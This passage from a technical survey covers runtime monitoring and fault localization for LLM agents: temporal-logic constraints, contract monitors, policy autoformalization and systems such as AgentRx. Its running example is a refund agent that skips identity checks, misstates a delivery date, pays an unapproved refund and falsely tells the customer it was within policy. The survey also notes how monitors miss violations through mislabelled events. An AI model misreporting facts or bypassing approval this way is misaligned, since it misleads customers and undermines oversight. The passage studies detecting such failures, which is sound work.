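To test the contracts, Han broke one mechanism at a time in 288 runs. In 72 of these, the system accepted an unverified report or counted two copies of one news story as independent evidence. It still gave the correct answer in 43 of the 72, usually with no sign of the violation outside its internal records. A language model identified the broken mechanism in 26% of the 288 runs when given only the agents' public outputs, and in 63% when also given the internal records.

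The same model was much worse at recognising missing evidence. Han removed decisive records from 768 sets of evidence, so that "undecided" was the only correct verdict, but the model still gave a definite verdict in 576. With the contracts written into the prompt, it gave a definite verdict in 53 of the 533 cases where it completed an answer. With worked examples added, it did so in 8 of 435. These figures probably overstate the benefit of the longer prompts, because across the whole test the model failed to finish 22% to 33% of its answers with them, mostly in cases where a violation had occurred. Han counts the comparison as inconclusive under criteria fixed in advance.

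The improvement also transferred poorly. On Han's own tasks, the model with the contracts in its prompt gave the same verdict after irrelevant records were removed in all 287 comparisons. On a system built by other developers, it did so in only 13 of 28. Han also applied the contracts to 156 multi-agent traces from TraceElephant. None contained enough evidence to establish any of the four violations, and 147 left all four undecided. Evidently, the fields that help a judge find the right step are not always the ones needed to prove that a rule was broken.

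### The refund run with and without the order record

Suppose first that the log contains every tool call and result, including the order record, and every identity check and approval. Then suppose that it contains only what the agent wrote, the note at step 4 and the email at step 7.

| Rule | Complete log | Agent's messages only |
|---|---|---|
| R1, identity | Violated at step 2: no earlier identity check | Undecided: no record of opening the order or of any check |
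| R2, delivery age | Violated at step 4: the note gives 15 days, the record 45 | Undecided: nothing to compare the note with |
| R3, approval | Violated at step 6: 45 days, payment made, no approval | Undecided: no delivery date, payment or approval |
| R4, true messages | Violated at step 7: the refund was not within policy | Undecided: depends on R3 |
| R5, amount | Satisfied: price and payment are both $40 | Undecided: neither amount is in the log |

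Huang's argument applies to R2. If the order record in a second run really showed 15 days and the agent wrote the same note and email, the two message logs would be identical, but only the original run would violate R2. Any checker that gives a definite verdict from the messages alone would therefore be wrong about one of the two runs. A judge would probably be wrong about the original, because the messages describe a recent delivery and a refund within policy.

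Adding the result of the order lookup to the message log would settle R2 but not R3, because a manager could have approved the refund without the log recording it. The log would then show that the note at step 4 was false, but not that the agent had made an unapproved payment, which is the failure to be explained.

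## Writing constraints that a program can check

When the log includes the order record, a program can compare the agent's "15 days" with the recorded 45 and get the same result every time. Somebody first has to write the shop's rule as a condition on recorded values. The condition for R5 covers only the payment step, while the one for R3 covers several steps because the approval has to come before the refund.

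### Conditions on one step

A program can test whether an argument has the right type, equals another value or belongs to a permitted set. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (Bouchekir, Safin and Bueno Momcilovic, 2026) applies such tests to an in-car assistant. Its checks reject a command to open the "FRONT" window because the window tool doesn't accept that value. They also block any location code that didn't appear in an earlier tool result, so the agent can't invent one.

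Some of these tests need a fact from elsewhere in the run. Under one policy, an assistant that turns on the air conditioning must also close every window that is more than 20% open. A language model translates this policy once into a tool to query, the fields to read, a comparison (greater than 20) and an action for each match (close that window). Ordinary code then applies the test. If the four windows are 25%, 100%, 0% and 10% open, the code requires exactly two closing calls.

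R5 and R2 have a similar form:

refund → amount = price

states_age → stated_age = recorded_age

The arrow means "if … then", so a condition is true at any step where its left side is false. The condition for R5 is therefore true at seven of the eight steps because the agent pays nothing there. It is true at step 6 because both amounts are $40. The condition for R2 fails at step 4, where the agent states 15 but the recorded age is 45. The price and the recorded age come from the order record, so the program has to keep them from step 2 onwards.

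### Conditions on the order of steps

R3 needs a notation for "before". Linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977, extends ordinary logic with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The original version describes sequences that never end. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues, 2020) uses a version for finite traces, which suits agents because their runs end.

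Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, apply this logic to agents. They record step i of a trace as

c_i = (n_i, a_i, r_i, i),

where n_i is the name of the tool, a_i its arguments, r_i its result and i the position. In the operators below, φ and ψ stand for any conditions.

| Operator | Symbol | True at step i if |
|---|---|---|
| Always | G φ | φ holds at step i and at every later step |
| Eventually | F φ | φ holds at step i or at some later step |
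| Next | X φ | there is a step i + 1, and φ holds there |
| Until | φ U ψ | ψ holds at some step j ≥ i, and φ holds at every step from i to j − 1 |
| Weak until | φ W ψ | φ U ψ holds, or φ holds at every step from i to the end |

A run satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the first step. The three refund rules become:

- R2: G (states_age → stated_age = recorded_age)
- R3: ¬late_refund W approval
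- R5: G (refund → amount = price)

The symbol ¬ means "not". The condition late_refund is true at any step that pays a refund more than 30 days after the delivery date in the order record.

The operator G in R2 and R5 means that the one-step condition must hold at all eight steps. R5 holds, and R2 fails because its condition is false at step 4. For R3, late_refund is false at steps 1 to 5 and true at step 6, and no step contains an approval. R3 therefore fails at step 6, and an approval at step 7 would not change that. This result depends on late_refund using the date in the order record. If it used the agent's note instead, the delivery would appear to be 15 days old and R3 would hold.

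If the formula used U instead of W, it would also require an approval to occur at some point, so an agent that correctly refused the refund and never asked for approval would violate it. AgentLTL's ready-made condition Before(a, b) is false if either event never happens, so the same agent would also violate Before(approval, refund).

The formula for R3 is also too generous in one respect, because a single approval permits every later refund, including refunds on other orders. To prevent this, the formula has to apply to each order o separately:

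∀o: ¬late_refund(o) W approval(o).

The symbol ∀ means "for every". AgentLTL evaluates a formula containing ∀ by collecting the relevant values from the trace and checking one copy of the formula for each value.

### How well agents follow such constraints

Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on twelve kinds of procedure, built from loops, branches and lists. The tools did simple arithmetic, so a program could carry out each procedure correctly and derive the constraints from that run. If constraint k has weight w_k, the compliance score of a run is

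C = 1 − (total weight of the violated constraints) / (total weight of all constraints).

Every model had the most trouble making calls in the right order. The check that all required calls occurred in the right sequence passed 11% to 69% of the time, depending on the model. Checks on arguments that came straight from the prompt passed 74% to 100% of the time. Part of this gap arises because a single misplaced call can make the sequence check fail.

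In the main experiment, Elkoussy and Perez ran each model 360 times in each of three settings. In one setting, the program only scored the finished runs. In another, it checked each call before execution, blocked violations and returned a warning. The agent could then try something else or repeat the same call. Blocking with a warning raised the average score for five of the seven models, for example from 0.60 to 0.87 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and lowered it slightly for the other two. The strictest setting ended the run after repeated violations of one constraint, and three models scored lower there than with no blocking.

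They also used the score as half of the reward for training a small model. On two kinds of procedure they left out of training, the model's share of correct answers rose from 8% to 46% and its compliance score rose from 0.63 to 0.80.

Runs with low scores did not always end in wrong answers. Without blocking, DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged a score of 0.74 but gave the correct answer in 94% of runs, while Qwen3-Next-80B averaged 0.87 but was correct in only 43%. Finding a violation in a failed run is therefore not enough to explain the failure.

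### Verdicts on an unfinished run

A program that checks calls before they happen has to judge a run that is still going. Suppose that the agent has made no late refund and has no approval. R3 holds so far, but the next step could break it. *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (2024) describes a logic with a third value, written "?", for this situation. Let u be the steps so far and v any possible continuation. The verdict on a formula is

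- violated, if the run u followed by v breaks it for every v;
- satisfied, if the run u followed by v satisfies it for every v;
- undecided, otherwise.

Han's rule for missing records has the same structure, but it covers every run that could have produced the log, whereas this definition covers every way the run could continue. When the run ends, there is no longer any doubt about how it will continue, but the doubt about which run produced the log remains.

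With complete records, the verdicts on the refund run develop as follows.

| After step | R2 | R3 | R5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| 4 | Violated: 15 ≠ 45 | Undecided | Undecided |
| 5 | Violated | Undecided | Undecided |
| 6 | Violated | Violated: late refund, no approval | Undecided: this refund matches, but another could follow |
| 7 | Violated | Violated | Undecided |
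| 8, run over | Violated | Violated | Satisfied |

This table is also useful after the run, because a violation should be recorded at the step where the verdict changes to "violated".

Rules with "eventually" have no such step. Suppose the shop also required an email after every refund, G (refund → F email), and the agent had closed the ticket without sending one. The agent could still have sent the email at any time before the run ended, so the verdict would become "violated" only then. AgentLTL waits until the end of the run to check such rules. The trace shows which step created the duty, step 6, but not which later step should have fulfilled it. De Giacomo and colleagues therefore split "undecided" into two verdicts. The rule is temporarily violated after the refund, then temporarily satisfied once the agent sends the email, since a second refund would create a new duty.

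A program does not have to reread the whole trace after each step. De Giacomo and colleagues translate each formula into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that moves between them as it reads the steps. R3 needs three states:

| Current state | Next step is an approval | Next step is a late refund | Any other step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Approved | Violated | Waiting |
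| Approved | Approved | Approved | Approved |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

On the refund run, the automaton stays in "waiting" for five steps and moves to "violated" at step 6. "Waiting" corresponds to the verdict "undecided", but a run that ends there satisfies R3 because it had no late refund.

### Separating the agent's duties from its surroundings

The agent's "15 days" could also have come from a faulty tool, and R2 alone does not distinguish that from the agent's own mistake. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, which uses constraints with two parts. The assumption A states what the agent may expect from its surroundings, such as tools and users. The guarantee G states what the agent must do. The agent keeps the contract if A → G holds, so it cannot break a contract whose assumption is false.

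During a run, a contract has one of three values. It is "idle" once the assumption is permanently broken, "fail" if the guarantee is permanently broken and the assumption is not, and "active" otherwise. A contract still active when the run ends gets a final check, which catches any unfulfilled duties.

For R2, the assumption could be that every order lookup returns a delivery date. In the refund run it does, so the contract fails at step 4 and the agent is at fault. ContrAgent can assess the note because its traces include the agent's text outputs as well as its tool calls. If the lookup had returned no date and the agent had invented one, the contract would be idle and the report would point to the order tool, even though the agent should not have invented a date. Whoever writes the assumption therefore decides in advance whether such a failure is attributed to the agent or the tool. The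 assumption could not require the date to be *correct*, because the log contains nothing to compare the tool's answer with.

The main experiment used SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks with explicit procedures. The procedure permits what the customer wants in some tasks and forbids it in others. Xiao and colleagues ran the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 40 tasks in each of seven areas.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked |
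|---|---|---|
| No procedure given | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

With a weaker model, the prompt blocked only 45% of the forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. SOPBench supplies its procedures as a tree of conditions, so this test involved little interpretation of prose. On recorded runs from 23 models, the contracts caught about 75% of the unsafe ones. Xiao and colleagues attribute most of the misses to rules that no contract covered.

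ContrAgent keeps the part of the formula that remains to be satisfied and simplifies it after each step, instead of building the complete automaton. Every violation it reports this way is real, but it can report a violation later than the step at which it became certain. The delay matters little when checking a finished run for compliance, but in a diagnosis it could place the violation at too late a step.

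### What "deterministic" guarantees

A check gives the same verdict every time if the program reads only the recorded trace and makes no random choices. If the program also queries a live database, the verdict may change between runs unless the log records the query's result. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), checking whether a refund goes to the original payment method requires such a query, because the history of tool calls may not include that information.

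Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026), in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, tested whether independently built checkers agree. They wrote rules for four principles of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. One rule forbids an agent to use personal data for marketing unless the person has consented earlier in the trace. They wrote the rules in Python, in a policy language called Rego, and as temporal formulas for MonPoly, an existing monitoring program. Python and MonPoly agreed on all 400 traces in one comparison, and Python and Rego agreed on all 720 in another. The comparisons covered each event that broke a rule as well as the verdict on the whole run.

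In a similar test in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) found that four monitors flagged the same 347 of 483 recorded attacks. Such tests cover only the traces that somebody tried, while a proof can cover every possible trace. In *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Systems*, Khan (2026) used a program verifier to prove that detectors for four types of error in shared memory report every case that meets the formal definition and no others.

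A program can test whether a verdict is repeatable and whether checkers agree on it, but neither agreement nor proof can establish that the formula expresses what the rule's author meant. Only people can decide what the rule should mean. If somebody typed 300 days instead of 30 in R3, every correct checker would report every time that the refund run satisfied it.

Kekatos and colleagues had this problem with their event labels. They identified approvals by searching tool names for certain strings, and one of these, "ack", also matched unrelated tools for the messaging service Slack. Four monitors given the same wrong labels would all have produced the same wrong verdicts. Even after the researchers corrected this and a related error, their rules fired on 29% of harmless runs in another collection, largely because ordinary tasks also involve sending email and moving money.

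The GDPR study also shows that careful readers can disagree about what a rule means. Kahani and colleagues describe their formulas as "one reasonable reading" of the law. They identified violations with a fixed procedure separate from the monitor, then gave a language model the text of the law and asked it to assess the cases itself. The model agreed in 100% of erasure cases but only 71% of consent cases. Kahani and colleagues trace the consent disagreements to the question of when a company that reuses a support channel needs new consent.

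Their monitor blocked every attempted violation when the data in each event was labeled correctly. When they removed 10% of these labels at random, up to 12% of the violations of a given rule got through. When they added wrong labels at the same rate, the monitor raised false alarms on up to 16% of harmless conversations. In general, a check's reliability depends on the accuracy of the logged text it reads.

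### Errors in translating policy text

Companies write their policies in prose, and language models now do much of the translation into formulas. According to *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026), models sometimes omit part of a statement, add requirements to it, or cover only the common cases. Some sentences also have no single formal meaning. For instance, R3 doesn't specify whether the 30 days end at midnight or at the hour of delivery.

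An omission can be hard to see even in a short rule. One policy in Kamath and colleagues' work allows a refund to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. Their formula accepts the original method or any payment method whose name contains "gift_card". It doesn't check that the card exists, so unless the refund tool does, the formula permits what the policy forbids. Another policy lets customers identify themselves by email or by name and postcode, but their example formula mentions only the email lookup, so a customer who gave a name and postcode would fail the check.

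People make such mistakes too. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) documents errors in reading and writing temporal formulas. One participant had to express that a condition holds for a finite number of steps, and wrote that it always holds.

Programs can catch some translation errors. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) had a model translate an 88-rule policy for a medical-records agent. Earlier researchers had coded only 23 rules for it by hand. A program rejected drafts with syntax errors, contradictions or rules that had no effect, and a second model assessed whether the remaining drafts matched the policy. In one test on ordinary tasks, the resulting rules blocked 85 of the 86 runs in which the agent tried to change a record. Mondl and colleagues take such figures as evidence that their rules cover more of the policy, but they did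 not measure whether the agent could still do its job, and rules that were much too strict would give the same result.

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) tests a model's translation of a rule into a logical formula without a correct formula to compare it with. The model translates the rule into a formula, the formula back into prose, and that prose into a second formula. A program checks whether the two formulas are logically equivalent. In tests on two Texas legal codes, the rules that failed this check showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much drift in meaning as those that passed. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because a model that misreads the rule at the start can translate its misreading consistently.

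*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) checks both that every relevant requirement has a rule and that every rule has a basis in the policy. For the second check, a model translates each rule back into prose without access to the original text, so it can't copy it. The developers also revise the rules until the rules agree with a judge on recorded decisions, or until someone finds that the judge was wrong. They note that this measures consistency with the model's interpretation of the policy, which may differ from the policy author's.

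A formula can also hold because there is nothing for it to check. Elkoussy and Perez checked answers to questions about software by requiring that every file, function or number in the answer appear in an earlier tool result, so an answer that contains none of these passes automatically. When they told the models to answer only from evidence, more answers passed, but for the larger models most of the increase came from refusals.

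### Rules that need judgement

Many policy rules can be written so that a program can check them. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) found that programs could enforce 93 of the 126 safety and security requirements it considered in three sets of agent tasks. The requirements that programs could not enforce include those about tone and persona.

R4, which requires messages about refunds to be true, resists only in part. De Giacomo and colleagues allow constraints that refer to the verdicts on other constraints, so one case of R4 could read

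G (claims_within_policy → R3 not violated so far).

At step 7, R3 is already violated, so the email breaks this rule. But claims_within_policy is hard for a program to check. The program can search for the words "within policy", but it would miss "you're well inside our refund window". Adding phrases catches the wordings that somebody thought of, but the agent can write any number of other false sentences about a refund, and the program still has no general test for truth.

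Studies disagree about how far programs can get without such a test. Kekatos and colleagues applied five general rules to R-Judge, a set of 571 agent records, and flagged 24% of the unsafe ones. They concluded that structural checks could not detect most of the harms, which lay in the meaning of the text. Xiao and colleagues flagged 87% of the unsafe records in the same set, and 97% of their alarms were correct. The low figure is therefore due more to the five rules than to the method. But Xiao and colleagues wrote their contracts from the benchmark's own list of risks, so the contracts may do less well on risks that the list leaves out.

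A language model can make the remaining judgement. An AgentLTL formula can include any function that returns true or false, so claims_within_policy could ask a language model for the answer. The rest of the formula would still be deterministic, but the model's answer might vary between runs. Storing that answer in the trace would make later checks repeatable, but it wouldn't make the answer more likely to be right.

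Bouchekir and colleagues limit the damage from a model's mistakes by separating its checks from those made by code. Findings that code can establish always stand. The model may only confirm or discard findings that the code has marked as uncertain, and it can't add its own. The system succeeded in 90% of attempts on ten tasks that tested whether the car assistant admitted what it could not do, and in 50% on ten tasks where the assistant had to resolve an ambiguous request. Code could verify that the assistant had asked the driver a question and received a "yes", but not whether the question had been necessary.

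## Choosing the critical step from a list of violations

Checking constraints produces a list of violations, which can be long, and someone still has to decide which violation caused the run to fail. Barke and colleagues marked 295 failures in 44 failed runs of Magentic-One, a team of five agents that handles web and file tasks. One run had 22 failures, but only one failure in each run was critical.

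In software engineering, specification-based fault localisation means finding a fault by checking which stated conditions were violated. AgentRx applies this idea to agents by checking each trace against constraints and passing the violations to a judge, which identifies the critical step. The first version of the paper tested it on 115 failed runs, and the current version uses 170.

### How AgentRx builds the list

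AgentRx first converts each log into a common format so that the same kind of check works on logs from different systems. The format is a numbered list of steps, each containing one or more events, such as a message or a tool call.

A language model then writes the constraints. Global constraints come from the tool schemas, which list the arguments that each tool accepts, and from the written policy if there is one. The model writes these once. Dynamic constraints come from the task and from what has happened in the run. If G is the set of global constraints and D_k the set of dynamic constraints for step k, AgentRx checks step k against

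C_k = G ∪ D_k.

In the refund run, R1 and R3 would be global constraints. At step 4, when the order record is already in the trace, the model could also write a dynamic constraint that the delivery age must be 45 days. The model can write constraints step by step, using only the trace up to that point, or all at once after reading the whole trace.

A constraint's guard can specify a step number, an agent, a tool or a text pattern. If the guard matches, AgentRx runs either a short Python program that the model wrote or a semantic check, in which a model answers questions about the trace. It then logs each violation.

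In one example from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, the agent tells a customer that 11 T-shirt options are available. The generated program extracts this number, counts the options marked as available in the latest product lookup and finds that the two differ. To extract the number, the program looks for digits followed by the word "available" and, if it finds none, takes the first whole number in the message. If the agent had written "our 2026 range has 11 T-shirts in stock", the program would have compared 2026, rather than 11, with the true count.

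A semantic check from the same set of tasks tests whether the customer confirmed an order change before the agent made it. The model marks each of three criteria as a clear pass, a clear fail or unclear. AgentRx discards the unclear ones and reports a violation only if a clear fail remains. This reduces false alarms, but a constraint that can't be judged from the trace looks the same as one that was satisfied, so an empty violation log is weak evidence that the agent followed the rules.

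| Part of AgentRx | What does the work | Deterministic? |
|---|---|---|
| Converting the log | Code | Yes, if no model helps with the conversion |
| Writing constraints | Language model | No |
| Testing guards | Code | Yes, once the guard exists |
| Programmatic checks | Code that a model wrote | Yes, once the code exists |
| Semantic checks | Language model | No |
| Recording violations | Code | Yes, for the same verdicts |
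| Choosing the critical step | Language model | No |

Two diagnoses of the same trace can therefore start from different constraints. Saving the constraints from the first diagnosis makes the programmatic checks repeatable, but the choice of critical step can still vary.

### How the judge chooses

The judge receives the task, the whole trace and the violation log. It may also receive a checklist of yes-or-no questions for nine categories of failure, such as misreading a tool's output or making a malformed tool call. It returns a step and a category. Its prompt includes a warning that some violations may be false alarms and others may be unrelated to the failure, so the judge can override any entry, even one that a program proved.

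For the refund run, the log would correctly list violations at steps 2, 4, 6 and 7. Barke and colleagues describe the judge as choosing the first step whose violations are enough to explain the failure, so that correcting that step would plausibly change the outcome. For the unapproved refund, this is step 4.

The prompt gives the judge a simpler procedure. The judge must find the first failure, check whether the agent later resolved it, and name that step if the agent did not. A judge who followed this literally would name step 2, because the agent never verifies the customer's identity. A judge could still choose step 4 by dismissing R1 as irrelevant, but the log would not support that decision, because each entry records only that a rule was broken at a certain step and not what followed from it.

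The simpler procedure does work on the T-shirt run. The agent broke the policy at step 3 by giving out product information before authenticating the customer, then miscounted the T-shirts at step 7. It authenticated the customer later, so the judge can pass over step 3 and reach the miscount, which is the labelled step. If the agent had never authenticated the customer, the procedure would have stopped at step 3, even though authentication doesn't affect how many T-shirts are available.

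The log can also lack an entry for the cause. In this example, the misreading at step 4 appears in the log because the shop has a rule about delivery ages, R2. Without R2, it would appear only if the model wrote a dynamic constraint for it. Otherwise, the judge would have to choose from three violations, none of them at step 4.

### How much the violations help

Barke and colleagues compared AgentRx with the same judge working without the list of violations. Besides τ-bench and Magentic-One, they used runs from earlier datasets and from Flash, a Microsoft system whose agents follow troubleshooting guides for cloud incidents. The table gives the best step accuracy for each group, in per cent.

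| Runs | Judge alone | Best AgentRx result | Configuration behind the best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | 29.9 | 42.7 | Violations, constraints written step by step; violations plus checklist in one shot did equally well |
| Flash | 80.2 | 82.5 | Checklist alone, without violations |
| Magentic-One | 32.6 | 36.4 | Violations plus checklist, constraints written in one shot |
| Earlier datasets | 51.9 | 61.5 | Violations, constraints written step by step |

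The Flash result is not evidence for constraints, because the judge that produced it was given no violations. The best result with violations was 81.7%. Flash runs are very short, with a median of three steps in the first version of the benchmark, which helps explain why the judge did so well without violations.

The percentages are consistent with groups of 39, 42, 44 and 45 runs, each diagnosed three times. If so, AgentRx found the right step in about five more runs on τ-bench and four more on the earlier datasets, but in fewer than two more on Magentic-One. The best configuration also differs between groups, and somebody diagnosing a new kind of agent would not know in advance which to use. A poor choice can make the judge less accurate than it is alone. This happened on the earlier datasets, where writing the constraints in one shot lowered accuracy to between 47.4% and 50.4%.

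These gains are smaller than those first reported. Microsoft's announcement of AgentRx, *Systematic debugging for AI agents*, gives an improvement of 23.6 percentage points in locating the failure, based on the original 115 runs. The largest improvement in the current version is 12.8 points.

Part of AgentRx's advantage over older methods comes from its prompt, which contains the failure categories and the annotators' procedure. In the first version, the model found the right step in 17.2% of 29 τ-bench runs with a slightly modified Who&When prompt, and in 32.2% with AgentRx's prompt, even without the list of violations. On 16 Magentic-One runs, both prompts scored 56.3%, but the Who&When method used about 16 times as many model calls.

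The first version also tested the parts of AgentRx separately on the same 29 τ-bench runs. Programmatic checks alone raised accuracy from 32.2% to 36.8%, and adding semantic checks raised it to 41.4%, so about half of the gain came from checks that a program can repeat exactly. In another configuration, global constraints alone reached 41.4%, dynamic constraints alone 43.7% and both together 48.3%. The violations also brought wrong answers closer to the labelled step. In the best configuration, the average distance fell from 5.7 steps to 2.4, which helps a developer who will read the surrounding steps anyway.

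The judge alone costs about $0.05 per run. One-shot AgentRx costs about $0.18, 81% of which is spent on writing constraints. If those averages apply to τ-bench, each additional correct diagnosis costs about a dollar. Human annotators needed about 20 minutes per run.

### Two ways that violations mislead the judge

Barke and colleagues analyse two of AgentRx's wrong answers. In one, AgentRx missed the real cause because the log contained so many violations of a different kind. Something similar could happen in the refund run if the shop also had ten rules about the wording of emails. The email at step 7 might break several of them, making the single entry for the misreading at step 4 easy to overlook.

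The other mistake involved a real violation that was only a symptom, as the false email at step 7 would be. The judge needed to know that the violation depended on an earlier mistake, which linking violations in a graph is meant to show. A more accurate checker would not have helped, because the check was already right.

An independent test showed the same crowding on a larger scale. Aksoy (2026), in *Specification-Based Fault Localization for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, adapted the AgentRx method to MAST, a collection of multi-agent traces labelled with 14 kinds of failure. In one set of 14 failed runs by software-repair agents, the system logged 513 violations, or about 37 per run. The main labelled failure in five of the runs was an agent continuing after it should have stopped, and the judge got all five wrong. Only 37 of the 513 violations came from constraints aimed at that kind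 of failure, while 157 came from those aimed at actions that contradicted the agent's reasoning.

On 18 MAST runs labelled by people, five dynamic constraints per step did no better than three. With three per step, the judge identified the main kind of failure in six runs, compared with one run for a judge without constraints. The annotators often agreed on several labels for the same run, and when any of them counted as correct, the difference shrank to seven runs against four. MAST has no labels for the responsible step, so these results don't show whether the constraints helped to find it.

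Aksoy also repeated the diagnosis of the software-repair runs ten times. Even at temperature 0, accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.5 points around a mean of 25.7%. Thirteen of the 14 logs yielded no global constraints because they included no agent prompts or tool schemas. Every violation came from a constraint that the model had written for that run.

### Fixed questions for every run

AgentRx can miss a cause if nobody wrote the right constraint. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentScope, a system that doesn't need new constraints for each run. It converts each trace into a graph of annotated steps and tests the graph against the same ten conditions. Each condition covers one kind of failure, such as repeating steps without progress, stopping too early or calling a tool incorrectly.

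Bi and colleagues call these conditions neural invariants. The one for mismatched actions is violated if there is an action at some step t, following a reasoning step, for which

¬aligned(purpose_{t−1}, action_t, tool_t, arguments_t).

Evaluating this formula requires a language model, because *aligned* is a prompt for the model to judge whether the action fits the purpose stated just before it. The other nine conditions also rely on such prompts, even the one about whether a tool call includes its required arguments, which ordinary code could check. Bi and colleagues say that predefined invariants make the results "more faithful and deterministic". Using the same questions each time makes diagnoses easier to compare, but the model's answers can still vary.

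The misreading in the refund run would probably count as "wrong context", which covers claims about tool results that do not appear in the trace. AgentScope would add it to a list of candidates, and a final model call would choose the one whose later effects best explain the bad outcome. The model would still have to choose between the misreading at step 4 and the payment at step 6.

Bi and colleagues compared AgentScope with the all-at-once and step-by-step protocols on Who&When and on AgentErrata, their own collection of 303 runs made by planting errors in successful ones. The table shows step accuracy in per cent when the judge did not have the correct answer to the agents' task.

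| Runs | Model | Better of the two protocols | AgentScope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, shorter | GPT-4o | 16.7 | 28.6 |
| Who&When, shorter | GPT-5.1 | 25.4 | 25.4 |
| Who&When, longer | GPT-4o | 17.2 | 22.4 |
| Who&When, longer | GPT-5.1 | 24.1 | 22.4 |
| AgentErrata | GPT-4o | 8.9 | 30.0 |
| AgentErrata | GPT-5.1 | 3.3 | 31.4 |

On Who&When, AgentScope helped GPT-4o but not GPT-5.1. Even for GPT-4o, numbering the steps may help as much on the shorter runs. AgentScope reached 31.8% on those runs when given the correct answer to the task, while Ma and colleagues got 40.5% by numbering the steps.

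Bi and colleagues attribute the GPT-5.1 results mainly to the labels. The labels in Who&When usually mark the first mistake, while AgentScope looks for the most damaging one. In one run, the labeled step is step 4, where a web agent retrieved search results without extracting the details it needed. Bi and colleagues consider steps 11 and 15 more important, because there the agent kept clicking on the same page without making progress. The run ended when a content filter blocked a model call, which is a third candidate for the cause.

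AgentScope's large lead on AgentErrata is hard to interpret. The planted errors come from the same ten categories as the invariants, which favours AgentScope. The other methods' scores also show an odd pattern. For example, GPT-4o's all-at-once answers were within one step of the planted error in only 4.2% of runs, but within three steps in 23.7%. A judge that had found roughly the right place should land within one step more often than that. A mismatch in step numbering could produce this pattern, in which case part of the lead would not come from the invariants.

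AgentScope also makes many model calls. In a sample of 20 runs, diagnosis took from 25 seconds for a 4-step run to about 750 seconds for a 120-step run, which required 242 calls.

### Rules taken from the agent's own prompt

Developers often put an agent's rules in its prompt, and *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) takes its constraints from these rules. The paper's system, AgentPex, uses a language model to extract only the rules that the prompt states explicitly. It extracted 68 rules about output and 36 about the order of actions from one airline agent's prompt. AgentPex also predicts a plan and a final state for each task.

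AgentPex leaves nearly all of the checking to a model, which gives each group of rules a score from 0 to 100. The exception is a list of forbidden tool sequences. A program compares each pair of consecutive tool calls with the list and gives 0 if it finds a match and 100 otherwise. Another program combines the scores. If S_i is the score for group i, w_i its weight and K the set of critical groups, the total is

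S = min( lowest S_i in K, Σ w_i S_i / Σ w_i ).

Taking the minimum score keeps good scores elsewhere from hiding a critical failure. The arithmetic is deterministic, but nearly all of its inputs come from a model, which Sharma and colleagues ran at temperature 1.

The evaluation of AgentPex used 424 runs from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench that covers airline, retail and telecom tasks. Of 58 successful runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 48 contained at least one violation. In one of them, a customer asked an airline agent to find and cancel duplicate bookings. The agent cancelled the right two but did not check afterwards that the cancellations had gone through. It also said the new itinerary "makes more sense", despite a rule against subjective remarks.

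Many of the violations had little effect on the outcome. AgentPex found 723 violations across all 140 Claude runs, and in 449 of them the agent wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message. Other violations matter even when the task succeeds. OpenAI's o4-mini skipped a required authentication seven times, much as the refund agent did at step 2. But as in the AgentLTL tests, finding a violation is not enough to explain why a run failed.

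The scores are somewhat predictive of failure. When one failed and one successful run were chosen at random, the failed run had the lower score for output rules about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A threshold of 65 points caught 48% of the failed runs. The individual reports of violations may be more reliable than these figures suggest, since human annotators reviewed 13 reported violations of output rules and found no false alarms. Checking a run costs about $0.019.

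AgentPex does not name a critical step. Sharma and colleagues point out that a single mistake can break several rules. For example, an invented argument in a tool call can violate the rules for that tool, take the agent off the predicted plan and leave the task in the wrong final state. AgentPex would then lower three scores for one mistake, and Sharma and colleagues leave merging such violations to future work. In the refund run, the misreading leads to the violations of R2, R3 and R4, while the violation of R1 is separate. A list of scores would show four broken rules but not that three of them came from the same mistake.

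## Rebuilding the dependencies between steps from the log

To find out which violations came from the same mistake, an investigator has to know which steps used the output of earlier steps. A step graph records this. Its nodes are the steps of a run, and an arrow from one step to a later one means something could have passed from the first to the second.

A step graph can contain three kinds of arrow:

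- Sequence arrows join consecutive actions by the same agent. One runs from step 3, where the refund agent opens the policy, to step 4, where it writes its note.
- Message arrows join the sending of a message to its receipt. One runs from the customer's confirmation at step 5 to the agent's next action at step 6.
- Data arrows join a step that produces a value to a step that uses it. One runs from the order record at step 2 to the note at step 4.

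A program can read sequence and message arrows from any log that records who acted, in what order, and who received each message. Data arrows are harder to recover. Since the 1980s, tools for debugging ordinary software have traced data by slicing, which starts from a wrong value and keeps only the statements that could have affected it. Slicing works because each statement names the variables it reads, but a language model receives its whole context at once, and its output rarely shows which parts it used.

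### How each arrow is known

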